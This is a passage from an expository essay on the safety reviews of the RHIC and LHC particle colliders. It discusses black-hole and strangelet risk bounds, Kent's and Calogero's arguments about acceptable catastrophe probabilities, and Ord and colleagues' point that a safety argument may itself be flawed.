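where ρ is the density of the surrounding matter, v is the speed at which the black hole and the matter meet, and r is the distance from which the black hole can pull matter in. At first it would have to tear single nuclei away from the electrical forces that hold them in place. Once r exceeded the width of an atom, matter would flow in more like a liquid down a drain. In both stages r is far larger than the black hole itself, so the calculation depends on the pull at a distance and not on the unknown physics inside.

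The important quantity is the crossover radius, the distance at which the stronger gravity of the extra dimensions gives way to ordinary gravity. It is typically five or six times the size R of the extra dimensions, but can be larger if they are strongly curved. The black hole's reach, r, grows quickly up to that radius. Beyond it, the black hole has only the weak ordinary gravity of a small mass, and r increases in proportion to its mass, M. The growth rate then depends on M², so the black hole spends most of the time small, and the time needed is inversely proportional to the crossover radius.

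Giddings and Mangano worked out two results, with distances in angstroms (an angstrom is a ten-billionth of a metre, about the width of an atom):

- If the crossover radius is below about 200 angstroms, growth beyond it would take at least three billion years, and growth up to it about as long again. The total exceeds the five billion years or so that the Sun has left.
- If the crossover radius is above about 15 angstroms, cosmic rays would have planted black holes in white dwarfs, the dense remains of dead stars, and each star would have been gone within roughly five million years. Astronomers know of white dwarfs more than a billion years old.

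Every possible crossover radius falls under at least one of these results, and those between 15 and 200 angstroms fall under both. The results overlap because a white dwarf has the mass of the Sun in a ball about the size of the Earth. Giddings and Mangano estimate that a black hole would consume a white dwarf about 19,000 times faster than it would consume the Earth. A black hole that could consume the Earth in five billion years would therefore consume a white dwarf in under 300,000 years.

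The margins vary with the number of extra dimensions. The first row uses the largest crossover radius that experiments then allowed.

| Extra dimensions | Shortest time to consume the Earth | Longest time to destroy a dense star |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (strongly curved) | 300,000 years | A few thousand years (white dwarf) |
| 2 | Tens of thousands of years | A few thousand years (white dwarf) |
| 3 | 6 to 80 billion years | 80 million years (white dwarf) |
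| 4 to 7 | About 100 billion years | 10 million years (neutron star) |

With four or more extra dimensions, a black hole would weigh only about 100,000 tonnes after 100 billion years. The evidence from stars is therefore needed only for the first two rows, where a black hole could destroy the Earth fairly quickly by geological standards.

The two columns use opposite worst-case assumptions. For the Earth, Giddings and Mangano chose whatever would make a black hole grow fastest. They treated rock as a liquid free to fall in, assumed that the black hole absorbed every captured nucleus completely, and ignored any repulsion from electric charge. For the stars, they chose whatever would make destruction slowest and least likely. They assumed that cosmic rays were made entirely of iron, which would produce the fewest black holes, and that a black hole slowed down only by gaining mass. In one stage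 of growth, the black hole's reach was known only to lie between two values, so they used the larger for the Earth and the smaller for white dwarfs. If they had used best guesses for both, an error could have made the risk look smaller than it was. With opposite assumptions, any error should mean that the Earth is safer, or the evidence from the stars stronger, than they calculated.

### Magnetic fields and eight white dwarfs

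Dense stars are less useful targets than this suggests, because many have powerful magnetic fields. A charged cosmic ray loses energy as radiation in such a field, so it may reach the surface with too little energy to make a black hole. A neutron star, the even denser core left by some exploding stars, has a field of at least 10⁸ gauss (the Earth's is about half a gauss). In that field, a proton arriving at right angles to the magnetic axis would have at most 1.8 × 10¹⁷ electronvolts left, barely enough to match the LHC's collisions.

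Giddings and Mangano found a way around this for neutron stars that have a companion star. Some of the cosmic rays heading for the neutron star would hit the companion instead, and any neutral black holes they made there would pass through the magnetic field undisturbed. But the number produced depends on how many high-energy cosmic rays are protons, which was uncertain in 2008. A second argument used cosmic neutrinos, which have no charge, but nobody had yet detected any at the required energies. Giddings and Mangano acknowledged both weaknesses, which matter little for the Earth's safety because neutron stars are needed only as extra evidence in cases where a black hole would already grow extremely slowly inside the Earth.

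The argument relies more on white dwarfs. A suitable one must have a magnetic field no stronger than a few hundred thousand gauss, about the mass of the Sun or more, and an age of at least 100 million years. The paper lists eight examples, the oldest about 2.5 billion years old. Even if all cosmic rays were iron, such a star would have collected more than 5,000 black holes in ten million years. The youngest stars on the list are not much older than the 80 million years that destruction might take with three extra dimensions, but several others are older than a billion years.

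Johnson contrasts this narrow base with the claims CERN rested on it. Giddings and Mangano had found no risk "of any significance". Ellis and colleagues, whose group included Mangano, wrote that black holes "present no conceivable danger", and CERN's Scientific Policy Committee then described the group's work as proof. In Johnson's summary, the danger went from "insignificant to inconceivable to impossible" as the papers moved up through the organisation. Johnson's criticism of the wording is fair. The objection that the committee cited the Sun as evidence is less fair, because Giddings and Mangano did use the Sun to exclude charged black holes.

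### Plaga's objections

Plaga posted his paper in August 2008, a few weeks before the LHC's first beams. He accepted Giddings and Mangano's calculations but thought they had left out two possibilities.

The first concerned black holes that evaporate slowly. Plaga took a model by Roberto Casadio and Benjamin Harms, with one strongly curved extra dimension, in which small black holes give off far less radiation than Hawking predicted. As one gained mass, its radiation would increase until it pushed incoming matter away as fast as gravity pulled it in. In Plaga's example, growth stopped at about one kilogram. The black hole would then turn everything it absorbed into radiation, with a power of 5 × 10¹⁶ watts, equivalent to 12 megatons of TNT every second or about a third of the sunlight that reaches the Earth. Inside a white dwarf, the same object would add too little heat for astronomers to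 notice. If Plaga was right, a black hole could ruin the Earth without destroying the stars whose survival was supposed to rule out that danger.

Giddings and Mangano replied within three weeks, in *Comments on claimed risk from metastable black holes* (2008). By the standard formula, a black hole of the size in Plaga's example would emit about a tenth of a microwatt, 10²³ times less than his figure. They argued that Plaga had applied ordinary gravity's relation between mass and radius where it does not hold, which turned a model of weakened radiation into one of enormously strengthened radiation. Plaga answered that his figure came from a different formula, the one in the Casadio and Harms model, and that Giddings and Mangano had assumed the standard theory he had set aside.

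In *Possibility of Catastrophic Black Hole Growth in the Warped Brane-World Scenario*, Casadio, Fabi and Harms (2009) solved their model's equations for a black hole that gains mass from rock while losing it to radiation. The outcome depends on the critical mass, at which the black hole would start to behave according to ordinary gravity. They tried critical masses up to 10,000 kg. Even at that value, the black hole never exceeded about 10⁻¹⁹ kg and began to shrink after travelling a few centimetres. They concluded that catastrophic growth was not possible in their model.

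Plaga agreed with this result for the range they had tested, but calculated that dangerous growth would begin just above it, at about 13,000 kg. Casadio and colleagues had dismissed such values as unreasonable, arguing that tests of gravity at short distances kept the critical mass below 1,000 kg. Plaga had a point here, because those tests allowed the extra dimension a scale of up to 44 thousandths of a millimetre, which gives roughly 100,000 kg in Casadio and colleagues' own formula. The scenario still depends on an extra dimension almost as large as experiments permitted, an unproven account of how black holes radiate, and a balance between radiation and infall that Giddings and Mangano disputed.

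Plaga's second, simpler objection was that the LHC might make lighter black holes than Giddings and Mangano had considered. They had considered only those with at least three times the mass at which gravity becomes strong, because existing theory cannot describe lighter ones reliably. If the lighter ones interacted less with matter than expected, they could pass straight through a white dwarf, and the star's survival would not show that they were safe. With two extra dimensions, an interaction ten times weaker than expected would be enough for them to pass through. Giddings and Mangano's reply did not mention this objection, and Johnson found no other response from CERN by the end of 2009.

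Their original paper contains part of an answer. A black hole can threaten the Earth only if its gravity captures matter, and the same gravity should slow it inside a star. But slowing a fast black hole depends on close encounters, where the theory is least certain, while its growth inside the Earth depends on its pull at longer range. The gap therefore remains, although it matters only if these black holes are also stable and neutral.

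Plaga proposed that CERN run the LHC but raise its energy in steps of about a factor of two, examine the data before each increase, and stop the machine if a detector picked up signs of a long-lived black hole. CERN did start at half the design energy, but because of technical problems.

### Evidence from RHIC and the LHC

The LHC needed a new argument about strangelets too, because Dar and colleagues' supernova bound was about 50,000 times weaker there. But by 2008 RHIC had been colliding gold for eight years, so Ellis and colleagues could use its measurements.

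RHIC's detectors had counted the particles of each kind that the collisions produced. The proportions matched those expected at about 1.6 trillion degrees, even for rare particles containing three strange quarks. A strangelet would break up at tens of billions of degrees, so this supported the panel's view that the collisions were far too hot to make one. The LHC's collisions would be at least as hot and would spread the protons and neutrons of the original nuclei more thinly, both of which make strangelets less likely there than at RHIC. But the danger from black holes, if there was any, would appear only at the LHC's higher energies.

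The measurements also tested some of the 1999 panel's assumptions. Light nuclei formed at RHIC about as often as the coalescence model predicted. The drops of free quarks flew apart within 10⁻²³ seconds, as the panel had expected when it dismissed strangeness distillation. The same furnace model also described collisions of copper nuclei, which are close to iron nuclei in size. This supports the panel's use of iron as a stand-in for gold. These results replace several of the panel's theoretical judgements with measurements, but they don't yield a probability or show that strangelets do not exist.

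The corresponding test for black holes could only be done at the LHC itself. An evaporating black hole should produce a burst of many energetic particles in all directions, and the teams at the two largest detectors, ATLAS and CMS, have searched for such bursts without finding any. In 2018 the CMS team reported that its data excluded black holes with masses up to about 10 TeV in some models with large extra dimensions. These searches count against the theories in which the LHC could produce black holes, but a stable, neutral black hole would have produced no burst and could have left the detector unseen.

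## How low must the ceiling be before a risk can be ignored?

The physicists who reviewed the two colliders calculated many risk bounds but had no rule for deciding whether a bound was low enough. Adrian Kent, who had been looking for loopholes in the RHIC bounds, addressed this question in a companion paper first posted in September 2000 and revised in 2003. He found almost no earlier attempts to answer it, apart from a limit of three in a million that the physicist Arthur Compton reportedly set for the first atomic bomb tests. Kent concluded that the RHIC bounds, though tiny by everyday standards, were much too high for a disaster that would kill everyone.

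The question mattered because physicists had used the bounds by themselves to reassure the public. In December 1999 Sheldon Glashow, a Nobel laureate in physics, and Richard Wilson wrote a commentary for *Nature*, *Taking serious risks seriously*. They went through the conditions for a strangelet disaster and called most of them unlikely, but admitted that "unlikely", "however many times it is repeated, just isn't enough" to calm people's fears. They relied instead on the bounds from the Moon and supernovae. In *Might a laboratory experiment destroy planet Earth?*, the theoretical physicist Francesco Calogero (2001) objected that they had repeated the lunar argument without mentioning the loophole that Dar and colleagues had found in it.

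### Expected deaths

Kent measured each bound by expected deaths, the probability of a disaster multiplied by the number of people it would kill. The world then had about six billion people. The main supernova bound was 2 × 10⁻⁸ over RHIC's planned ten years, and multiplying the two gives 120. The same sum for some of the other bounds gives very different results:

| Evidence | Bound over ten years | Ceiling on expected deaths | Bound per year |
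|---|---|---|---|
| Moon, iron on iron at RHIC energy | 10⁻⁵ | 60,000 | 10⁻⁶ |
| Stars, if strangelets destroy them very slowly | 2 × 10⁻⁶ | 12,000 | 2 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Supernovae | 2 × 10⁻⁸ | 120 | 2 × 10⁻⁹ |
| Moon, iron on iron at AGS energy | 2 × 10⁻¹¹ | 0.12 | 2 × 10⁻¹² |

Kent's figure of 120 is the expected number of deaths if the true risk from RHIC were as high as the bound allows. He thought the true risk was exactly zero if current theory was right, but used the figure to test whether the bound was low enough. If one would not go ahead at that level of risk, the bound is not enough reassurance by itself, although it might still form part of a wider case. Kent guessed that most people would tolerate fewer than about ten certain deaths for the sake of RHIC, and he was confident that no government would have authorised a machine that was sure to kill 120.

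Kent argued that a one in fifty million (2 × 10⁻⁸) chance of killing six billion people is at least as bad as the certain death of 120. People ignore other risks of about that size all the time, such as an American's chance of dying in a shark attack in a given year. Kent's argument rests on two principles from the theory of risk. The first is that sensible people will pay extra to avoid a gamble, which is why they buy insurance even though the insurer expects to profit. The second is that each additional death is at least as bad as the one before. Someone who rejects his conclusion will probably have to reject the second principle and hold that deaths matter less when there are more of them. Few people would want to defend that, and many believe that deaths matter more if they end humanity.

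Álvaro De Rújula, who wrote the supernova paper with Dar and Heinz, told *New Scientist* in October 2000 that it was "absurd" to multiply the bound by the world's population. He would have been right if anyone had offered the product as a forecast, but his objection does not answer Kent, who asked whether the bound could reassure people by itself. Dar and colleagues needed it to, because they rested their claim of safety "beyond reasonable doubt" on the bound. They had set theory aside on the grounds that it could not settle whether RHIC would make strangelets.

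### A limit from radiation policy

Kent also compared the bounds with rules for other dangerous activities, which none of the physicists had done. Britain's National Radiological Protection Board required solid nuclear waste sites to keep the risk of serious harm below one in 100,000 a year, and to keep reducing it until it fell below one in a million. These limits applied to the most exposed group, usually a few to a few hundred people. A typical accident the Board had in mind would kill fewer than ten. Kent took the policy to mean that Britain would not accept more than a one-in-a-million annual risk of killing about five people.

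That is 5 × 10⁻⁶ expected deaths a year. For a disaster that would kill six billion, the probability that gives the same figure is

5 × 10⁻⁶ ÷ (6 × 10⁹) ≈ 10⁻¹⁵ per year

and Kent argued that an acceptable bound should be well below this. The supernova bound is two million times higher, and even the lowest bound in the table is 2,000 times higher.

The derivation depends on adding up deaths. RHIC would have passed the Board's rule if the rule limited the risk to each person, because a bound of 2 × 10⁻⁹ a year is 500 times lower than one in a million. Kent's figure is much stricter because a collider disaster would kill everyone together. His two principles support adding up the deaths, but the Board wrote its rule for small groups and had not considered whether to do so. A different policy would also have given a different figure. Kent claimed only that treating the bounds as adequate was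 wildly inconsistent with at least some established policy.

### Future lives

The figure of 10⁻¹⁵ counts only people alive at the time. Kent then made a rough estimate of how many others would never live. He assumed that about ten billion people could inhabit the Earth at any one time for the billion years it has left, and that each would live for a hundred years. This gives

10¹⁰ × 10⁹ ÷ 10² = 10¹⁷ lives

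or ten million times the present population in round figures. Dividing the earlier limit by ten million gives 10⁻²² a year. Counted this way, the supernova bound would allow an expected loss of two billion lives.

Kent found some support for this in the Board's rules, under which people at any time in the future should have at least as much protection as people alive now. But the Board was protecting future people from waste that might harm them, and it does not follow that their never existing would be worse for anyone. Kent acknowledged the difficulty and asked whether the loss would be theirs or ours. He thought it would be both, but conceded that either answer raises problems.

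Kent suggested a question that avoids some of them. Would it be far worse for everyone to die than for almost everyone to die, if the planet stayed habitable? The number of immediate deaths is nearly the same, so anyone who answers yes must place great value on the generations that could follow. Someone who answers no can use the limit of 10⁻¹⁵ instead of the stricter one. Kent did not know which answer most people would give and thought the public had hardly discussed the question.

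### Would such limits stop everything?

Critics told Kent that his limits left out the benefits of the research. He partly agreed, since RHIC might have led to a discovery that saved many lives, and the chance of that could easily exceed 10⁻¹⁵. But he denied that the objection affected the figure of 120 deaths, because people who would refuse to build a machine that was certain to kill 120 people have already taken its benefits into account. The physicists had claimed that the risk was negligible, whereas a comparison of costs and benefits, which Richard Posner later attempted in monetary terms, could show only that the risk was worth taking.

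Another criticism was that such strict limits would halt much of human activity. Kent asked for examples. He also believed that more theoretical work, perhaps with some cautious preliminary experiments, could almost certainly have lowered the RHIC bounds a great deal.

The collider reviews give him some support. The panel's bound on vacuum decay, 2 × 10⁻²⁶ over RHIC's life, comes to 2 × 10⁻²⁷ a year, which is below even the stricter limit (though vacuum decay would destroy far more than the Earth). The panel's version of the supernova bound, which also counted collisions involving iron nuclei and lower energies, comes to about 10⁻²² a year. That easily meets the limit of 10⁻¹⁵, if one accepts the panel's reasons for counting those collisions and its answer to the loophole about short-lived strangelets. Within a year of the panel's report, Jes Madsen found a new theoretical obstacle to the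 growth of strangelets. So meeting the limits was not hopeless, although it might have meant a delay.

### The asteroid comparison

Some advisers to Brookhaven and CERN preferred to compare the colliders with natural dangers. An asteroid 10 km across strikes the Earth about once in a hundred million years and might well wipe out humanity. Allowing for some chance of survival, Kent put the risk of extinction from such impacts at between 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻⁹ a year. Under the "asteroid test", which a Brookhaven memo discussed in February 2000, an artificial risk is acceptable if it is below about 10⁻⁹ a year. A more cautious version requires the risk to be far below that.

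Calogero chaired the council of Pugwash, an organisation of scientists concerned with the dangers of modern weapons, and had learned of the collider question from Kent. He thought an artificial risk should be up to ten thousand times smaller than the natural one. He said he would probably approve a worthwhile project if he had a reliable guarantee that its risk of ultimate catastrophe was below one in a trillion (10⁻¹²) a year.

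The RHIC bounds do surprisingly badly on a test that people proposed to justify them. The main supernova bound, 2 × 10⁻⁹ a year, is twice the simple limit, and the bound for slowly consumed stars is 200 times that limit. The lowest lunar bound is well below the simple limit but still twice Calogero's limit.

Kent was unconvinced by the comparison in any case. Nearly everyone now alive will die within 120 years, but an industry that killed 10,000 bystanders a year could not excuse those deaths by pointing out that natural causes kill far more people. People also don't have to accept the risk from asteroids, since astronomers can look for them and engineers might one day deflect them. Kent acknowledged that many thoughtful people found the test reasonable. The comparison is useful for deciding where to direct effort, because it shows whether a new danger adds much to those humanity already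 faces, but it does not justify imposing an avoidable danger on people who have not agreed to it.

A limit on the risk from each project also does not cap the total risk. Calogero meant his figure for large undertakings that few institutions can afford, and he warned that humanity would probably not last many more centuries if every individual claimed the right to run such a risk. He was thinking of some experiments in molecular biology and genetic engineering, which a few people can carry out cheaply. If six billion people each ran a one-in-a-trillion risk every year, the combined risk would be about 0.6% a year, and humanity would have even odds of surviving another 115 years.

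### What the panel withdrew

The 1999 panel's first report made claims that fail any of these tests. It called a bound of one in ten thousand comfortable, and it described the supernova result as "a factor of 10⁸ below the value required for the safety of RHIC". The supernova bound was 2 × 10⁻⁸, so the required value would be 2, but no probability can be higher than 1. By that standard, RHIC would have counted as safe unless it was practically certain to destroy the Earth.

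Kent pointed this out, and in May 2000 Jaffe and colleagues posted a second version without these remarks. Their refined calculation improved the lunar bounds tenfold. Their refusal to name an acceptable limit dates from this version. They also dropped the first report's final sentence, in which they had claimed to demonstrate that cosmic rays gave "ample reassurance". According to Calogero, the new version stated instead that the cosmic-ray evidence was not "central to the argument for safety at RHIC".

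How could four distinguished physicists have called a one-in-ten-thousand risk of destroying the world comfortable? In a note that he added to his paper in 2015, Kent guessed that they had overlooked an exponent. On the first report's weakest assumptions, if RHIC would make one dangerous strangelet on average, cosmic rays would have made about 10,000 on the Moon. The chance that the Moon would escape all of them is

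e⁻¹⁰'⁰⁰⁰

which as a decimal begins with more than 4,300 zeros. The Moon has survived, so a near-certain disaster at RHIC is out of the question. It is tempting to think that a number so small will also take care of any lesser risk.

But the risk sits inside the exponent. If the chance of a disaster at RHIC is q, the average number of strangelets on the Moon is 10,000 × q, and the Moon's chance of survival is

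e⁻¹⁰'⁰⁰⁰ ˣ ᵠ

For a risk of one in a thousand, the Moon's chance of surviving would be e⁻¹⁰, or about one in 22,000, so its survival is still strong evidence against a risk of that size. For a risk of one in ten thousand, the chance would be e⁻¹, or 37%, so its survival hardly counts against the risk. At the usual 95% confidence level, the Moon's survival rules out only risks above about three in ten thousand.

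Kent offered this as a guess, and the panel may have had something else in mind. But his guess fits the remark about a factor of 10⁸, which also mistakenly treats anything short of near-certain disaster as safe.

Kent's note contains an error of its own. He wrote that the panel's weakest assumptions could not support a bound better than "1 in 36788", but he meant one in ten thousand multiplied by e⁻¹ (about 0.36788), which is 3.7 × 10⁻⁵, or one in 27,183. For the panel's revised bound of 10⁻⁵, the corresponding figure is about one in 272,000. The error does not affect his argument, and he considered the extra factor of e⁻¹ unimportant.

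Calogero took the revision as proof that open criticism works, and wanted reviews to include it from the start. A "blue team" would assess the danger as objectively as it could, while a "red team" would seriously try to show that the experiment was dangerous. Kent had recommended much the same and wrote his paper on loopholes as a red-team contribution. Calogero thought all the reviews so far had been blue-team work, done in good faith but with too much concern for public relations. When he raised the danger in private, some particle physicists joked about it, yet they insisted that biologists needed outside oversight for experiments on genes.

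### What was left for theory to do

After the revision, the panel's case rested on theory. Kent complained that Brookhaven had originally publicised a different case. He was right about the emphasis, but the panel's first report had already stated that theory alone was enough to exclude any danger. Kent thought relying on theory might be defensible and left the question open. Calogero was not seriously worried, because he trusted the experts' unanimous judgement, but he was disturbed that they had made so little effort to quantify the risk. He said he would be puzzled if less than a few per cent of the cost of the experiments had gone into doing so.

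Like Kent, Calogero objected to multiplying the small probabilities from theory by the cosmic-ray bound. When an eminent colleague suggested doing so, Calogero answered with an example. A box holds one black ball and one white one, so in theory the chance of drawing black is a half. About half of past draws were also black. Multiplying the two figures would wrongly give a quarter, because both are evidence about the same probability.

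Even someone who multiplied them would need a factor of two million from theory to bring the supernova bound down to 10⁻¹⁵ a year. If the panel's coalescence model is right, theory easily provides that, because the model put the chance of RHIC ever making a typical dangerous strangelet at about 2 × 10⁻³⁵, far below every limit that Kent or Calogero proposed. But the model describes hypothetical matter, and the chance that it is wrong is much greater than 2 × 10⁻³⁵.

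## What if the safety argument itself is wrong?

The doubt about the coalescence model applies to any calculation of a very small risk. Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute made this general point in *Probing the Improbable*. If a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion, that figure assumes the report's argument is sound. Anyone deciding whether to go ahead needs the overall chance, which includes the cases where the argument fails.

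Let X stand for the catastrophe and A for the argument being sound. Then

P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A)

where P(X|A) means the probability of X if A is true. The report supplies only P(X|A).

Ord and colleagues worked through an example. Suppose the report's figure is one in a billion, the argument looks very solid, and the chance of a serious flaw in it is one in a thousand. Suppose also that the catastrophe is unlikely even if there is a flaw, again with a chance of one in a thousand. The sum is

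(10⁻⁹ × 0.999) + (10⁻³ × 10⁻³) ≈ 10⁻⁶

or just over one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure. Nearly all of it comes from the second term, so a more refined report that lowered its own figure to one in a trillion would make almost no difference. Even a report that calls the catastrophe impossible only sets the first term to zero.

This correction matters only when the stated risk is very low and the stakes are high. Adding 0.001 percentage points for possible error would double a risk of 0.001% but raise a risk of 10% only to 10.001%. An extra one-in-a-million chance of a billion deaths is worth a special study, while the same chance of a house fire is not.

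### Why doubt raises a very low figure

Ord and colleagues argued that a flaw is more likely to have made the report's figure too low than too high, because almost any other value is larger than a figure already close to zero. An online essay, *Confidence levels inside and outside an argument*, gives the example of an election model that puts the incumbent's chance of winning at 999,999,999 in a billion. If the model turns out to be broken, a person who knows nothing else should go back to about 50%. By contrast, Bob's chance of winning a lottery against a billion other players is about one in a billion to begin with, and a mistake about how the lottery works is no more likely to favour Bob than anyone else.

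So P(X|not A) is roughly the probability one would have given X without the argument. According to the essay, an argument that one trusts at 99% can reduce that probability by at most a factor of a hundred, even if the argument's own figure is one in 10²⁰.

People who disagree about the colliders often disagree about this starting belief. Someone who had no idea whether RHIC would destroy the Earth, and so put the chance at 50%, would still put it at 0.5% after hearing a cosmic-ray argument that they trusted at 99%. A physicist who started at one in a billion would end up at one in a hundred billion after hearing the same argument. But the physicist's starting belief rests on theoretical arguments, which could also be unsound.

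### How careful arguments fail

Ord and colleagues divided an argument into its theory, its model and its calculations. To estimate whether an asteroid will hit the Earth, for example, astronomers take a theory of gravity, build a model by choosing which bodies to include and measuring their positions and speeds, and then calculate the paths. If T, M and C mean that the theory is adequate, the model is adequate and the calculations are correct, then

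P(A) = P(T) × P(M|T) × P(C)

"Adequate" means accurate enough for the purpose, so Newton's theory of gravity can pass even though Einstein's has replaced it.

Ord and colleagues gave historical examples of each kind of failure. In the nineteenth century Lord Kelvin calculated from the Earth's heat that it was 20 to 40 million years old. His theory was inadequate because nobody then knew about radioactivity, which supplies extra heat. The physicists who designed the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test knew the stakes were high, but they predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because their model left out the contribution of one form of lithium. The fallout killed a Japanese fisherman. NASA lost its Mars Climate Orbiter in 1999 through a calculation error, when one piece of software used imperial units and another expected metric ones. On this classification, the possibility of extra dimensions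 meant that the 1999 panel's dismissal of black holes might have rested on an inadequate theory.

How often such failures occur is hard to measure. Ord and colleagues cited several rates:

- Journals in a large biomedical database had retracted about 6 papers in every 100,000. One statistical study estimated that the rate would be between one in a thousand and one in a hundred if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones.
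- Hospital staff get the dose wrong in about 1 to 2% of drug administrations, although lives depend on it.
- In a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, about 11% of the statistical results contained errors, mostly from rounding and copying.

Ord and colleagues inferred from the hospital figures that one mistake per thousand simple calculations was not an unreasonable guess for risk assessors. They allowed that error rates may be lower in physics than in medicine, the source of most of their figures. Many errors are harmless. The 1999 panel misstated its black-hole ratio by a factor of more than ten billion, and Kent made an error while correcting the panel, but neither mistake changed a conclusion. Retractions are a better guide to serious flaws, though they don't include flaws that nobody has found.

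Dar and colleagues' supernova paper used about 30 steps to reach its bound of 2 × 10⁻⁹ a year on the risk of disaster. If each step had a one in 10,000 chance of a mistake, the chance of at least one mistake would be about 0.3%. Ord and colleagues wrote that this would "easily overshadow" the paper's bound. But 0.3% is only the chance of a flaw, and we still have to multiply it by the chance of disaster if the argument is flawed. The product would exceed the paper's ten-year bound of 2 × 10⁻⁸ only if the chance of disaster over those ten years, given a flaw, were above about one in 150,000.

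*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) applies the same reasoning to the LHC, using a one-in-ten or one-in-a-hundred chance that the safety assessment is wrong. It finds that this chance makes up most of the upper bound on the risk. The bound is valid because the probability of disaster given a flawed assessment can't exceed 100%, but it would be absurd as an estimate of the risk, since that would mean disaster follows whenever a safety assessment is flawed.

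### Who would have noticed a vacuum decay?

Ord and colleagues also pointed to a flaw that others had already found in the case for RHIC. Hut and Rees, and later the 1999 panel, had treated humanity's survival as evidence that cosmic rays do not set off vacuum decay. Tegmark and Bostrom (2005), in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, objected that this ignores observer selection, the bias that arises because nobody survives such a catastrophe to observe it. Suppose vacuum decay typically destroyed a region like ours every 10,000 years. Very few regions would last for billions of years, but any observers would be in one of those few and would look back on a long and peaceful history, just as people on Earth do.

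This bias affects the lunar argument much less. If a strangelet had consumed the Moon, people could still have evolved on Earth and seen the result, so the existence of observers does not guarantee an intact Moon. Tegmark and Bostrom made the same point about the other planets of the solar system, none of which has collapsed into a black hole or turned into strange matter in 4.6 billion years. They extended it to planets around other stars and to stars more than ten billion years old. The argument is weaker if the destruction of a planet or moon would throw out particles that also destroyed the Earth, but this problem is smaller for distant stars than for the Moon.

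Vacuum decay leaves no such evidence, because a bubble expanding at the speed of light would arrive together with the first sign of it. Tegmark and Bostrom therefore looked for evidence in the date of the Earth's formation:

1. They took a model of how many habitable planets had formed at each time since the Big Bang.
2. If vacuum decay strikes a region once every τ years on average, the region's chance of lasting until time t is e⁻ᵗ/ᵗᵃᵘ, where "tau" is τ. Planets that form early are therefore more likely to last until observers evolve. If τ were a billion years, a planet four billion years older than the Earth would have had about 55 times the Earth's chance.
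3. The Earth formed late, about 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang. If τ were short, most observers would live on planets that had formed much earlier, and so late a date would be a fluke.

The date rules out values of τ below 2.5 billion years at 95% confidence, and below 1.1 billion years at 99.9%. Tegmark and Bostrom concluded that natural catastrophes of this kind happen at most about once in a billion years. They combined this with the 1999 panel's report, which said dangerous events would be at least a thousand times more common in nature than in accelerators. The resulting upper bound on the risk from accelerators was 10⁻¹² a year, which they called "reassuringly small".

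Kent disputed nearly every part of this in *Planetary catastrophe risks cannot generally be inferred from the Earth's formation date*. Some dangers, such as strangelets, black holes and asteroids, threaten planets only after they form. A planet that forms late has the same chance of surviving these dangers for its first few billion years as one that forms early, so the risk can't be inferred from the date of formation. Kent also pointed out that on sufficiently cautious assumptions the panel's evidence supported a factor of only ten, not a thousand, and he did not find a 10⁻¹² risk of destroying the Earth reassuring.

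His main objection does not defeat the argument about vacuum decay, because a decay would destroy the region where a planet was going to form. The extended version of Tegmark and Bostrom's paper uses the formation date chiefly for that case and relies on other planets and stars for the rest. Taken at face value, survival suggests less than about one decay in the 13.7 billion years since the Big Bang. The corrected limit is one per billion years, which is only about 14 times weaker. This correction would raise the panel's bound for RHIC's gold collisions from 2 × 10⁻²⁶ to about 3 × 10⁻²⁵.

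Some philosophers doubt that the repair was necessary. *Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010) argued that observer selection makes people systematically underestimate how often observer-destroying catastrophes occur. Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, replied that long survival is good evidence of safety. He imagined a Martian who would exist whatever happened on Earth. Seeing that life on Earth had lasted for a very long time, the Martian would reasonably infer that fatal eruptions there were rare. A person on Earth has the same evidence and should draw the same conclusion, even though that person could not have observed that life had died out.

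Thomas argued that Tegmark and Bostrom had taken the existence of observers for granted and asked only what the Earth's late formation added, even though the existence of observers is itself evidence that decay is slow. Using survival for 13.7 billion years alone, he ruled out a decay timescale τ below 4.5 billion years at the 95% level, a stronger limit than their 2.5 billion. *Observational Selection Effects in Quantum Cosmology* (2007) likewise treats survival to a sufficiently late time as strong statistical evidence against fast decay, but not as proof.

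In an online discussion opened by Rose (2024), Lukas Finnveden noted that the selection effect might return if people reasoned as though they were random members of a narrow group, such as observers at the same stage of their civilisation's history, though he thought it unreasonable to use such narrow groups. Thomas's argument seems more convincing, but vacuum decay remains the best bounded of the collider fears either way. Ord and colleagues emphasised that RHIC had run for five years before anyone noticed the flaw, but correcting it, if it was a flaw, did not change the conclusion.

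### What the LHC's safety case would need

For the LHC, Ord and colleagues asked how small the chance of error would have to be. They set the loss at 6.5 billion lives and, for illustration, allowed 1,000 expected deaths, which is far more than Kent would have accepted. Then

P(X|not A) × P(not A) < 1,000 ÷ (6.5 × 10⁹) ≈ 1.5 × 10⁻⁷

They supposed that only one in 10,000 arguments of this quality has a serious flaw, which they considered generous. Even then, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15%. They thought it too bold to assume so low a value without a substantive argument, and concluded that CERN's safety report should not be the final word. They wanted a multidisciplinary group to estimate the missing quantities, though they expected the LHC to start without those estimates.

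But 0.15% is not an especially demanding figure. Ord and colleagues used 0.1% in their own worked example, for a catastrophe that was unlikely even if the report was flawed, and 0.1% would pass this test, with 650 expected deaths. For black holes, there was also a substantive argument for a low value. Even if Giddings and Mangano had made a serious mistake about white dwarfs, the LHC would be dangerous only if suitable extra dimensions existed and black holes did not evaporate but did lose their electric charge. Ord and colleagues did not estimate how likely that combination was.

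Kent's stricter limit is a 10⁻¹⁵ chance of disaster a year. If the safety argument has a one in 10,000 chance of being flawed, the yearly chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 10⁻¹¹ to meet that limit. That number seems hard to defend by judgement alone.

### Can further arguments remove the doubt?

Any argument might be flawed, so this reasoning could seem to forbid everything, including dropping a pencil. Ord and colleagues answered that nobody knows of a plausible way for a dropped pencil to destroy the world, so dropping it and not dropping it seem equally likely to do so, and the two remote possibilities cancel out. That answer does not apply to the colliders, because people had proposed ways that running them might cause a disaster, but no ways that leaving them off would. Ord and colleagues also did not say how plausible a mechanism must be before the two possibilities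 stop cancelling out.

They also applied their method to their own paper. Suppose there is a 90% chance that they are wrong and that people should take safety reports at face value. In the earlier example, the risk would then be

(0.9 × 10⁻⁹) + (0.1 × 10⁻⁶) ≈ 10⁻⁷

which is still a hundred times the report's figure.

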